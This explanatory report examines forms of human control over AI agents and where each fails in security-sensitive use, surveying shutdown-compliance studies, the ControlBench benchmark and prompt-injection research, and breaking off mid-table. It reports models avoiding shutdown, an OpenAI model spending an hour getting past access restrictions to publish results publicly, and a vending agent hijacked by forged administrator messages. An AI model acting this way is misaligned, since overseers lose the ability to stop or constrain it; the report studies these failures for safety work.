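# Forms of human control over autonomous AI systems and where each fails in security-sensitive use

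## What the forms of control are

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools or machines. It may read a mailbox, change code or disconnect a computer, and it chooses most of the steps without asking. Its operator is the person or organisation entitled to direct it. An agent may do exactly what the operator typed, do what the operator would have typed with more time to think, or act on standing permission, sometimes for weeks without an order. These forms of control fail in different ways, and the differences matter most where an attacker may be trying to steer the agent or where a single mistaken action does irreparable damage.

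### Control, oversight and alignment

The word "control" has no settled meaning in writing on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) complains that even long discussions of losing control seldom establish what control people had in the first place. It cites a military definition of control as a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. A management textbook defines it as the process by which managers get the people they supervise to carry out intended strategies. In engineering, a controller manipulates an input so that an output behaves as desired. The paper proposes a broader definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, a person can be in control without controlling any AI system, and can lose control even though no AI system has gained any. One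 of the paper's examples is courts swamped with fabricated evidence.

A narrower sense of control is more useful to someone who has to stop a running agent. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) takes its definition from research on company boards, where control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". For an AI system, this means the ability to start, change or stop what it does.

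*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes instruction, the human ability to convey to a system what it should do, from control, the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when people cannot understand or instruct the system by the normal means. An operator whose agent has followed every order so far has good evidence of successful instruction, but she finds out whether she has control in this stricter sense only when an order fails. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) seems to be written with such failures in mind, since it covers how far people can observe a system's state and the process and cost of transferring control.

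Oversight is watching and reviewing what a system does, with or without the power to change it. Manheim and Homewood distinguish it from control by timing and level. Control is operational, and people exercise it before or while the system runs, whereas oversight either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event. An alarm that alerts a person to odd behaviour is oversight, and it prevents nothing until that person uses a control, such as an off switch. They acknowledge that the boundary depends on how one defines the system. A factory line whose products a human inspector checks can be seen as an automated line with oversight added, or as one larger system with a human control inside it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) combines the two ideas, defining control as the ability to exercise oversight and to adjust or halt unwanted behaviour. They still differ in practice,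 since a security team with a perfect log of an agent's actions but no way to interrupt them has oversight without control.

Alignment concerns the system's aims. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. A system may share its operator's aims and still not stop when told. Suppose an operator halts an agent halfway through moving a database, for a reason she has no time to explain. The agent shares her goal of an intact database, but it calculates that a half-moved database is useless to everyone and finishes the move.

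Li, Feng and Sun (2026) base their argument in *Position* on this gap. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it stays useful when no such signal is present. They gave 900 high-risk tasks, each with a restriction or stop condition, to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent carried on despite the restriction or stop condition in 63% of the tasks, and in 58% after the researchers added publicly available safety extensions. However, they generated candidate tasks with jailbreak techniques, which disguise a request so that a model's safety training does not catch it. An agent that failed may have been fooled by a disguise rather than have ignored an order to stop, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

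Uuk and colleagues argue instead that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and safety measures may be enough to control an unaligned one. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they have different systems in mind. Uuk and colleagues mean one that robustly pursues what its developers intend, which presumably includes stopping when the developers say so. Li and colleagues mean the kind that current training produces, which tends to behave well on the whole and is what operators have to work with. Uuk and colleagues also grant that alignment with a developer may reduce a user's control, since the system may refuse the user's requests.

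### Four ways of taking an order

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates four types of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses a model of its passenger to infer that they probably need a restroom, and pulls over at the first rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at the gym because it judges that the passenger could benefit from a workout.

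Yampolskiy classed the voice assistants of the time, such as Apple's Siri, as being under explicit control. He was mainly writing about superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and used the four types in arguing that people cannot have both control and safety. The types also apply to less capable systems. For example, a person who runs an agent that manages a company's firewall can have any of the four types of control over it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), the journal version, kept the same types and car example. Both versions also mention a hybrid in which human and machine merge into a single entity, but this matters little to an organisation that deploys software agents.

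*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines the four types of control more precisely than the car example does. In general, system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of the state space, the set of all possible states of the world. The four types differ in which desire the agent acts on. Under explicit control, the agent takes the person's expressed desire literally. Under implicit control, it first reformulates that desire slightly, using common sense as a safety measure. Under aligned control, it also infers the person's intention and acts on the desire it takes the person to have had. Under delegated control, it decides for itself which desire would be best for the person in the long term and acts on that.

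Under implicit control, the car still stops as soon as it safely can, and the system only adds limits that the passenger left unsaid, such as not stopping in this lane or at this speed. Under aligned control, the system treats the order as evidence of the passenger's goal, so the car may pass several safe places to stop because none of them has a restroom. In practice, the two will often be hard to tell apart, since a limit that seems obvious to one person looks to another like a guess about the passenger's motives. Delegated control is easier to recognise because, unlike explicit, implicit and aligned control, it doesn't need an order to interpret.

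Each added layer also makes the agent harder to predict. Under explicit control, the operator needs to know the wording of the order and what it does when executed. Under implicit control, she must also guess how the agent will apply common sense, and under aligned control, she must guess how it models her. Under delegated control, she must anticipate its view of what is good for her, which she may never have heard. Uuk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and control. Giving the agent more freedom to interpret requests reduces the harm from malicious or badly worded ones, but it also reduces control, because people cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict.

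Uuk and colleagues also rename aligned control "intention-based control" to distinguish it from the broader concept of alignment. This is reasonable, because an agent under aligned control may badly misread its operator's intentions and act on that misreading, in which case it is not aligned with her. Both names refer to a system that acts on what it infers the person wants.

Their account of delegated control differs from Brcic and Yampolskiy's older one, though they do not mention the difference. In theirs, the system acts on what it believes humans would approve of, while the older account has it act on what is best for the person. A stop at the gym might be good for a passenger who would never have approved it. Neither account quite fits the agents that firms now deploy. With these, the firm usually delegates certain powers, such as blocking suspicious accounts, and the agent decides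 when and how to use them. In all three cases, the system acts without waiting for an order.

Yampolskiy mentions other classifications. One, by Hossain and Yeasin, has six roles, starting with an operator that carries out commands and a servant that carries out intent, and ending with a commander that replaces the human. In another, Gabriel asks whether a designer should align AI with people's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed or informed preferences, or well-being. Like Yampolskiy's list, both move roughly from the words of an order to someone's judgment of what would be good. None of the three includes standing rules, which still apply even though nobody issued them as orders today.

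### Standing rules as a fifth form

Under compliant control, standing rules bind an AI agent whatever anyone orders it to do. Organisations already control people largely through rules that outlast any single order. A bank clerk must check a customer's identity before opening an account, without being told each time, and a manager in a hurry cannot waive the requirement. Machines also work under standing limits. Manheim and Homewood give the examples of aircraft guidance systems, which crews may use only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather, and medical infusion pumps with fixed dose ranges. Compliant control is not one of the four published types, but it belongs beside them because an account of control that covers only single orders leaves out much of how a hospital or a bank governs what happens inside it.

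*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a philosophical account of a similar form of control. Before the agent starts work, the person it acts for writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions (circumstances in which the agent must hand a matter back to a human). The agent plans and acts within those bounds. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next run. The paper's example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may miss the one reply that disclosed a student's unpublished result.

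Part of the idea comes from management theory. Peter Drucker's manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the subordinate's work, and assesses the performance afterwards. Much of what a manager wants from people is never written down. New employees learn it from colleagues, and a manager can ask them whether they understand why a rule matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent offers no reliable equivalent, so somebody has to write down what a human subordinate would have picked up. Manheim and Homewood draw a similarly demanding requirement from engineering. They argue that limits set in advance are enough without a human watching only if the designers have formalised all the relevant systems and scenarios. Designers can do this for a fuel injector pump, but a research group's correspondence is much harder to formalise.

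Baum and colleagues classify all this as oversight. Manheim and Homewood classify limits set before operation as control. Control seems the better label for a binding rule, because such a rule changes what the agent does, not just what people learn about it.

A standing rule can operate alongside any of Yampolskiy's four types. The car in his example has no such rule, but its manufacturer could add one that forbids halting in a live traffic lane unless a collision is imminent. Even a car that takes its passenger literally would then keep driving until it reached the shoulder when told to stop. It would do the same if the passenger wanted to stop immediately because they had smelled smoke.

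### What makes a deployment security-sensitive

Most mistakes by most agents do little harm. If an agent drafts a clumsy reply, for example, the reader only has to correct it. A deployment is security-sensitive if someone may attack the system, or if the system's access lets one wrong action do serious or irreversible harm.

Failures should be counted differently when there is an adversary, because an attacker who finds an error that occurs once in ten thousand ordinary runs may be able to produce it on demand. Brcic and Yampolskiy therefore treat safety as a matter of worst-case guarantees and model it as a game against an ideal adversary. The attacker does not need to break into anything, because agents read web pages, support tickets and email, and may follow instructions that someone has planted there. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection.

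Privileged access determines how much damage a successful attack or a mistake can do. Agents act through credentials, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes as the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. An agent with an administrator's credentials can do most of what the administrator can, and so can anyone who manages to steer it.

Another form of control is the ability to reverse what an agent has done. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome for a system as any state, whatever the size of the loss, from which it cannot return to the states it desires. A small archive that an agent erased with no copy left may therefore count, while a day-long outage that ends with everything restored does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for operators to be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as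 pause, redirect and stop them, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting the effects. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks may be impossible where agents take consequential and irreversible actions. For example, halting an agent after it has published a patient's file does not make the file private again.

Speed makes the other conditions worse. Manheim and Homewood describe a mismatch in which harm occurs before a person has time to understand what is happening and react. People need that time whether they approve each action (in the loop) or watch and can step in (on the loop). Speed becomes a problem when an agent with wide access and an open-ended task acts in seconds and the result is permanent, because later review cannot correct it. Fuel injection also runs far too fast for human supervision, but engineers manage it with fixed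 limits.

### A hospital case

A hypothetical case helps compare the five forms. A hospital runs a security agent that can isolate machines, block accounts and reroute traffic. A security analyst sees signs of an intruder and types, "Take server 12 off the network." She does not mention, and may not know, that server 12 also relays live patient monitoring data from the bedsides of one ward to the nurses' station. The agent has the credentials to disconnect the server and can do so within a second. If an alarm then fails to reach a nurse, resending it an hour later will not help.

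Under explicit control, the agent disconnects server 12 at once, and the ward's monitoring goes down with it.

Under implicit control, it moves the patient monitoring to a standby server first and then disconnects server 12 as ordered.

Under aligned control, the AI system infers that the analyst wants to contain the intruder, so it blocks every connection to server 12 except the monitoring feed. The server therefore stays on the network.

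Under compliant control, the AI system delays carrying out the order and asks the senior nurse on duty for consent, because a standing hospital rule forbids it to disconnect any machine in use for patient care without that consent.

Under delegated control, the system detected the intruder, decided on its own how much of server 12 to cut off, and acted minutes before the analyst typed anything.

Which response is best depends on facts that are not in the order. The explicit response is dangerous if the ward has no other monitoring, but it may be right if the intruder is half a minute from spreading through the whole hospital. The implicit response works only if the standby server exists and is clean. If the intruder came in through the monitoring feed, aligned control leaves open the one connection he needs, and compliant control gives him until a nurse is found. The order may also have come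 from someone who had taken over the analyst's account and wanted the monitors dark, in which case the agent under explicit control has carried out the attack exactly as ordered.

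## Explicit control: whether a running system obeys its orders

In the hospital case, the agent under explicit control cut off server 12 within a second of reading the order. That example assumes the agent obeys, which is a weaker assumption for an agent than for ordinary software. A language model receives its operator's orders as text, along with the files, web pages and messages it reads as it works, and all of them affect what it does next. People therefore have to measure whether it will stop on command halfway through a job.

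### Whose order prevails, and what enforces it

Developers start by ranking the sources of instructions. The system prompt, standing text that the organisation running the agent writes and users don't normally see, ranks highest. User messages come next, followed by anything the agent finds in a document. Developers train models to follow this ranking, with partial success. Li and colleagues cite tests in which models often failed to put system instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones.

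Models also differ in which source they follow when instructions conflict. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a system prompt stating that a server's owner had authorised a read-only check, then had them log in to the server, where a welcome notice prohibited automated access. OpenAI's GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all five. Either choice is defensible, but an operator would want to know beforehand which to expect.

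The analyst has four main commands. A stop order ends the work. An override replaces a decision the agent has already made. For example, if she sees that the agent is about to cut off server 12, she can tell it to leave the server connected. A redirection gives the agent a different goal, such as examining server 14. A restriction lets the task continue but puts some machines out of bounds, or makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it touches them.

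Redirection is harder for an agent to obey than a stop order, because the agent has to discard the work that no longer applies and keep the rest. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing the request partway through. Even capable agents often kept relying on assumptions from the old request or gave answers that did not fit the new one.

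Any of these commands can act on either the model or the program that carries out its requests. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, as *The Law of Stop* explains, and a separate program that holds the mail account's credentials sends the email. An order given as text goes to the model, which may or may not act on it. An enforced order acts on the program, for example by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, and takes effect whatever the model produces.

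Munirathinam compared two ways of halting an agent by running six models through the same mock task, with a halt notice appearing partway. When the agents simply read the notice, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those. When a program around the model scanned for the notice and ended the run, all 120 runs stopped. Munirathinam points out that this perfect score follows from the design, since the program leaves the model no turn in which to carry on. The low stopping rate without the program is therefore the more informative result.

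The program can enforce orders only on activity it controls. If the hospital's agent has already scheduled a firewall change on another machine for midnight, ending the agent's run at eleven does not cancel the change.

### Five requirements

Li and colleagues divide controllability into five requirements. Authority means that control signals have a defined ranking and the system reliably follows the higher-ranked one when they conflict. Interruptibility means that a stop order takes effect in time and also blocks other routes to the same goal, including work the agent has delegated. A verbal refusal does not count if the actions continue. Runtime enforceability means that the control constrains the deployed system itself, for instance by blocking a forbidden action, whereas training only makes obedience more likely. Persistence means that an order still holds many steps later, after the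 agent has read a lot of other text. Auditability means that people can check afterwards which control signals arrived and how the system responded. Li and colleagues present these requirements as a design target and do not claim that a complete technical solution exists.

The list is useful because "the agent disobeyed" can cover different faults. Suppose the analyst tells the agent to leave one ward's machines alone. It complies for an hour and then, forty steps later, restarts one of them. The agent accepted her authority at the time, so the fault was in persistence, and repeating the order every few minutes might have prevented it. Repetition would not help with an agent that ranks her below the instructions in a software manual. Auditability, unlike the other four, stops nothing by itself. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, it is a form of oversight.

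None of the five settles who should have the authority to order a halt. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, but *The Law of Stop* notes that the Act does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence. At the hospital, the nurse is the first to see the ward's readings disappear, but she has no account on the security system. California's rules for oil refineries address this by guaranteeing every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

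### How an order can go wrong

Even an agent that meets all five requirements can do harm by obeying. Safety engineers can find such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen without any part breaking. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that can lead to those losses. She then maps who controls what, examines how each control action could be unsafe, and looks for the causes.

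At the hospital, the losses are a patient deteriorating unnoticed and an intruder controlling the network. The control action is disconnecting server 12. In STPA, an action like this can be unsafe in four ways: it can be missing, wrong, mistimed, or applied for the wrong duration.

If the disconnection doesn't happen, the intruder spreads. The agent may have read the order and continued its own investigation, but often nobody gives the order. *The Law of Stop* reports that only about 3% of unstable aircraft approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. Its analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently, found no stop in roughly 80%. For agentic systems that someone could in principle have stopped, people mostly lacked the technical means, and less often the legal authority.

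The disconnection is wrong when it causes the hazard itself, and here perfect literal obedience does the damage. The analyst was entitled to give the order, the agent executed it exactly, and the ward lost its monitoring. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. An agent that obeyed more reliably would cause this harm more reliably. The fault lies in the analyst's picture of the network, which did not include the ward, and nothing in the agent's response corrected it. (Some orders defeat literal obedience altogether, such as Yampolskiy's example "Disobey!")

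A disconnection may come too late, after the intruder has moved to another machine, so that the ward loses its monitoring without any benefit. It may also come too early, before the standby server has taken over the feed. Chemical plants have the same problem, because an abrupt halt can release pressure and heat that the running process contained. Machinery standards therefore distinguish cutting the power immediately from stopping the machine in a controlled way and then removing the power.

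Stopping the agent itself can go wrong in the same way. If the analyst halts it while it is moving the monitoring feed between servers, both servers may be left without the feed. The EU AI Act calls for a halt "in a safe state", which the agent can reach here only by finishing or undoing the move. A strict count of actions after the order would class either as disobedience.

Duration is the easiest of the four to overlook. The disconnection ends too early if the agent routinely restores servers that are down and reconnects server 12 twenty minutes later, with the intruder still on it. It lasts too long if the agent only follows orders and nobody tells it to reconnect the server after technicians have cleaned it. Lawmakers have largely neglected duration. *The Law of Stop* surveys forty AI governance instruments, of which seven contain binding requirements about stopping and none fully specifies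 when operation may resume.

### ControlBench

Li and colleagues' ControlBench contains 900 high-risk tasks, 150 in each of six categories: establishing lasting unauthorised access, tampering with software that others rely on, running unauthorised operations on a system, extracting hidden instructions, evading rules and monitoring, and gathering information about an organisation's own systems (internal reconnaissance). One figure caption in the paper gives seven categories, but the main text and appendix both list six, which matches the total of 900 tasks.

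The agent ran on GPT-5.2 inside OpenClaw, an open-source framework that let it read and write files, run commands and use the web. Li and colleagues tested it in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials. The agent failed to yield in 63% of tasks. That share fell to 58% with publicly available safety skills, which are written directives added to the agent's instructions, and to 59% with a framework that learns and selects such directives automatically.

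Internal reconnaissance had the worst figures, at 0.93 without safeguards and 0.90 and 0.91 with them. Lasting unauthorised access came next, at 0.75 without safeguards and 0.71 and 0.72 with them. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and added cautious language but still made progress towards the forbidden goal.

These numbers measure obedience less directly than they appear to, both because the tasks include disguised requests and because of how the runs were scored. Another language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read each run and labelled it harmful or not. According to the paper, this judge received the full transcript, the attack goal, the category and the jailbreak method. That list omits the control condition, which is the restriction or stop order that the agent was supposed to respect. A judge with only those inputs can identify dangerous actions, but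 it has no separate statement of the order to check them against.

The paper's sample tasks raise the same doubt. It prints six, in shortened form, and none contains an order to stop. In the reconnaissance example, the agent has to inspect low-level system information to diagnose a driver conflict, which is close to a routine request from an administrator. An agent that complies may have received no order that it could defy. This may partly explain why reconnaissance scored so high.

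The settings also differed in more than their safeguards. The agent without safeguards had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the two protected versions had 600 seconds and five retries, in a different computing environment. Li and colleagues attribute the drop of four or five points to the safeguards, but less time and fewer attempts could account for some of it. If so, the safety directives had even less effect than reported, which supports the researchers' view that skills of this kind are not a control mechanism.

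The benchmark mainly tested GPT-5.2, so it also gives little idea of how other models would do. It does show that one capable agent with broad permissions did most of the dangerous things that cleverly worded tasks led it towards. Testing whether an agent obeys a stop order requires a harmless task and an unambiguous order.

### Plain orders to stop

Munirathinam tested whether running agents obey an order to halt. Agents on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried out a routine health check of a server and received the order after their first or second command. In 20 runs the order appeared in the output of the agent's last command, and in 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation. None of the 40 runs stopped. When the order appeared in command output, the agents never mentioned it, which may be correct, since forged orders arrive by that route too. When it arrived as a message, they always acknowledged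 it in their summary, but first ran an average of about two and a half more commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the order only in command output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs. All three models are now well behind the best available, so these rates are out of date, but newer models have also noticed orders without obeying them.

An earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them midway that requesting the next one would shut them down. Thorstad (2026) reviews the results sceptically in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had not been told to allow it. An explicit instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction also said that it took priority over any other. Thorstad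 concludes that the problem was largely limited to one model, and that clear instructions with clear reasons might remove most of the remaining avoidance.

*The Law of Stop* highlights a different result from the same experiment. Models were more likely to resist when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, where it should carry more weight, than when it appeared in the user's message. Thorstad's reading may be right about most models, but it offers limited reassurance to a security team, which runs one particular model and cannot count on it to obey an order just because the order has a high formal rank.

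In the most recent measurement, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to shut down, and noted what the model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They ran 63,000 tests, combining 50 tasks or sessions from each source with six wordings of the request, ten points of interruption and seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

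Under these conditions the models nearly always stopped. The failure rate was 0.8% for the bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% for the command-line jobs and 1.4% for the developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had failure rates of 0.3% or less in all three settings. In a smaller set of runs on the two benchmarks, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as plain text with no way to check them, and most models did much worse.

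| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Fable 5 is the clearest example of how much the setting matters. It obeyed every request it could authenticate but ignored nearly a quarter of those it could not. Some of this disobedience may be sound judgment, since an agent that halts for any text telling it to halt is easy to sabotage. Even so, an operator's stop orders will sometimes fail if they are sent as plain text.

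Doubt about the sender does not explain every failure, because 60.8% of the noncompliant responses on SWE-chat came after the agent had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. When another request warned that it had used 95% of its budget and must cease all activity, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry. On the two benchmarks, most agents that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

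The low rates should also be treated with caution. Biyani and colleagues recorded the response to a single request and blocked the commands that the models proposed, so a reply agreeing to stop does not prove that a live process would have ended. They did not test whether an agent would try to prevent someone from giving the order. Language models acting as outside judges also found it easy to recognise the benchmark transcripts as tests, though they found this harder with the developers' sessions. If the tested models noticed as well, they may have behaved better than they would in ordinary use.

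The contrast with ControlBench's 63% is still large, and differences between models don't easily explain it. Current models mostly obey a plain, authenticated order to stop harmless work, but an agent given a disguised dangerous task often carries it out. In a security-sensitive deployment, even a 1% failure rate is a reason not to rely on text commands alone, because an operator is most likely to need to stop a system when something has already gone wrong.

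### An order to post only to Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure of explicit control involving an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. During an evaluation, staff gave the model a public challenge that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the challenge's own instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published its results.

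The model followed instructions that came with the task over instructions from the operator, which is a failure of authority. Runtime enforceability also failed, because the restriction on outside access was supposed to hold whatever the model decided. The restriction had looked stronger than it was because earlier models gave up on the public submission when they met it.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was slight because the submission disclosed a training method that helped the other entrants. If the file had contained patient records or a customer's passwords, other participants would still have seen them before OpenAI closed the submission.

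After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, a failure of persistence, and trained this one to do better. It also added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that it judged all the missed ones low-severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on that machine, which failed only because it timed out.

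## Telling an operator's order from an attacker's

The instructions that led OpenAI's model to publish its results on GitHub came from the organisers of a public challenge, who meant no harm. An attacker can also leave instructions where an agent will read them. An agent that obeys every order is as useful to the attacker as to its operator, so obedience protects the operator only if the agent can tell whose order it is reading. Language models do not do this reliably because of the form in which they receive text.

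### One stream of text

Suppose the analyst asks the hospital's security agent to search last night's server logs for signs of an intruder. A program around the model places this request after the system prompt, in which hospital staff have described the agent's job and limits. The program puts a marker in front of each part to show where it came from, joins the parts into one text, and splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model processes as numbers. The model then predicts one token at a time, adding each to the end of the sequence. When the new tokens spell out a request to open the log, the program opens it and adds the contents to the same sequence. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, so the hospital's rules, the analyst's request and a line that a stranger caused to appear in the log all influence it.

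The markers are themselves tokens. Developers train the model to give more weight to the text after some markers than to the text after others, but this is only a learned tendency. Nothing in the computation stops a sentence in the log from having the same effect as one in the system prompt.

Engineers fixed a similar problem in older software. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form, and a badly built site runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never runs the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns security staff not to expect the same fix for prompt injection. A language model has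 no separate route for data, because internally there is "only ever 'next token'".

An agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in a document, either. A support ticket asking for a password reset is an instruction, and the hospital wants the agent to act on it. A digital signature, like the one Biyani and colleagues let their models check, can prove that a stop order is genuine, but nobody signs most of the log entries, emails and web pages that an agent reads. Nor does hostile text have to look like an order. It may be a false statement, for instance that technicians retired server 12 last week and forgot to disconnect it. (A false story from the agent's own user, as in some of ControlBench's disguised tasks, is a different problem.)

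### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on his behalf. The hospital's agent becomes one if it acts on a log entry planted by an attacker. Logs record what outsiders send to the hospital's machines, so an outsider can get text into one without breaking in. Suppose an attacker plants an entry that looks like a security team notice ordering the disconnection of server 12. He has no account at the hospital and couldn't disconnect anything himself, but the agent has the credentials, so the network accepts its command and cuts the server off. The ward loses its monitoring even though no password leaked and every access check worked.

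*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classes prompt injection as a threat to an agent's reasoning, and confused deputies as a threat that appears once the agent can use tools. Planted text can make a chatbot without tools give a bad answer, but it can make an agent with an administrator's credentials take down a server.

An AI agent ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office, where it talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how an attacking model sent the agent a message that falsely appeared to come from a trusted administrator. The attacking model achieved all three of its goals: the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Explicit control failed because the agent obeyed an attacker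 that had no authority to direct it.

Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can make an attack less likely and less damaging but can't remove the weakness.

### Training a model to rank instructions

The most direct defence is to train the model to follow the ranking that puts the system prompt first and documents last, which Wallace and colleagues call the instruction hierarchy. The model sees conflicts between levels, and training rewards it for following the higher one. This makes forged orders less likely to work, but any particular one could still succeed because the same model that reads the attacker's text also has to enforce the ranking.

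Early tests overstated how well such training worked. Researchers usually tested a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using adaptive attackers that propose a text, observe the result and revise. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected orders, 2% of attacks succeeded in the fixed test and 96% in the adaptive one. Two other defences only reworded the prompt, by marking trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time in fixed tests and more than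 95% in adaptive ones.

Newer models do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

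Those are rates per attempt, and an attacker can make many attempts. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker can develop attacks on one model and use them on another. The contest made attacks easier in one respect, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single planted text.

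OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, the attacking model from the vending machine test. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defending models for resisting them and finishing their original task, so each side faced a harder opponent as the other improved. When OpenAI ran GPT-Red on the contest's scenarios again, less than 4% of its attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human contestants' recorded attacks. On harder tests that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". Much of the testing also used attacks from GPT-Red, which had supplied the training attacks, and a differently built attacker might find other weaknesses.

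Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, built a different test at Google DeepMind. In each of 100 scenarios, sixteen agents in eight teams of two shared notes while searching for a working attack. Each agent could test 20 texts, for a maximum of 320 per scenario. The goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a health reading while the user was booking a tutoring session. The harmless goal separates whether a model obeys the instruction hierarchy from whether it recognises danger, since a model might refuse a harmful action even after accepting the attacker's order as valid. The table shows the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model.

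| Model under attack | Held for 150 attempts | Held for up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
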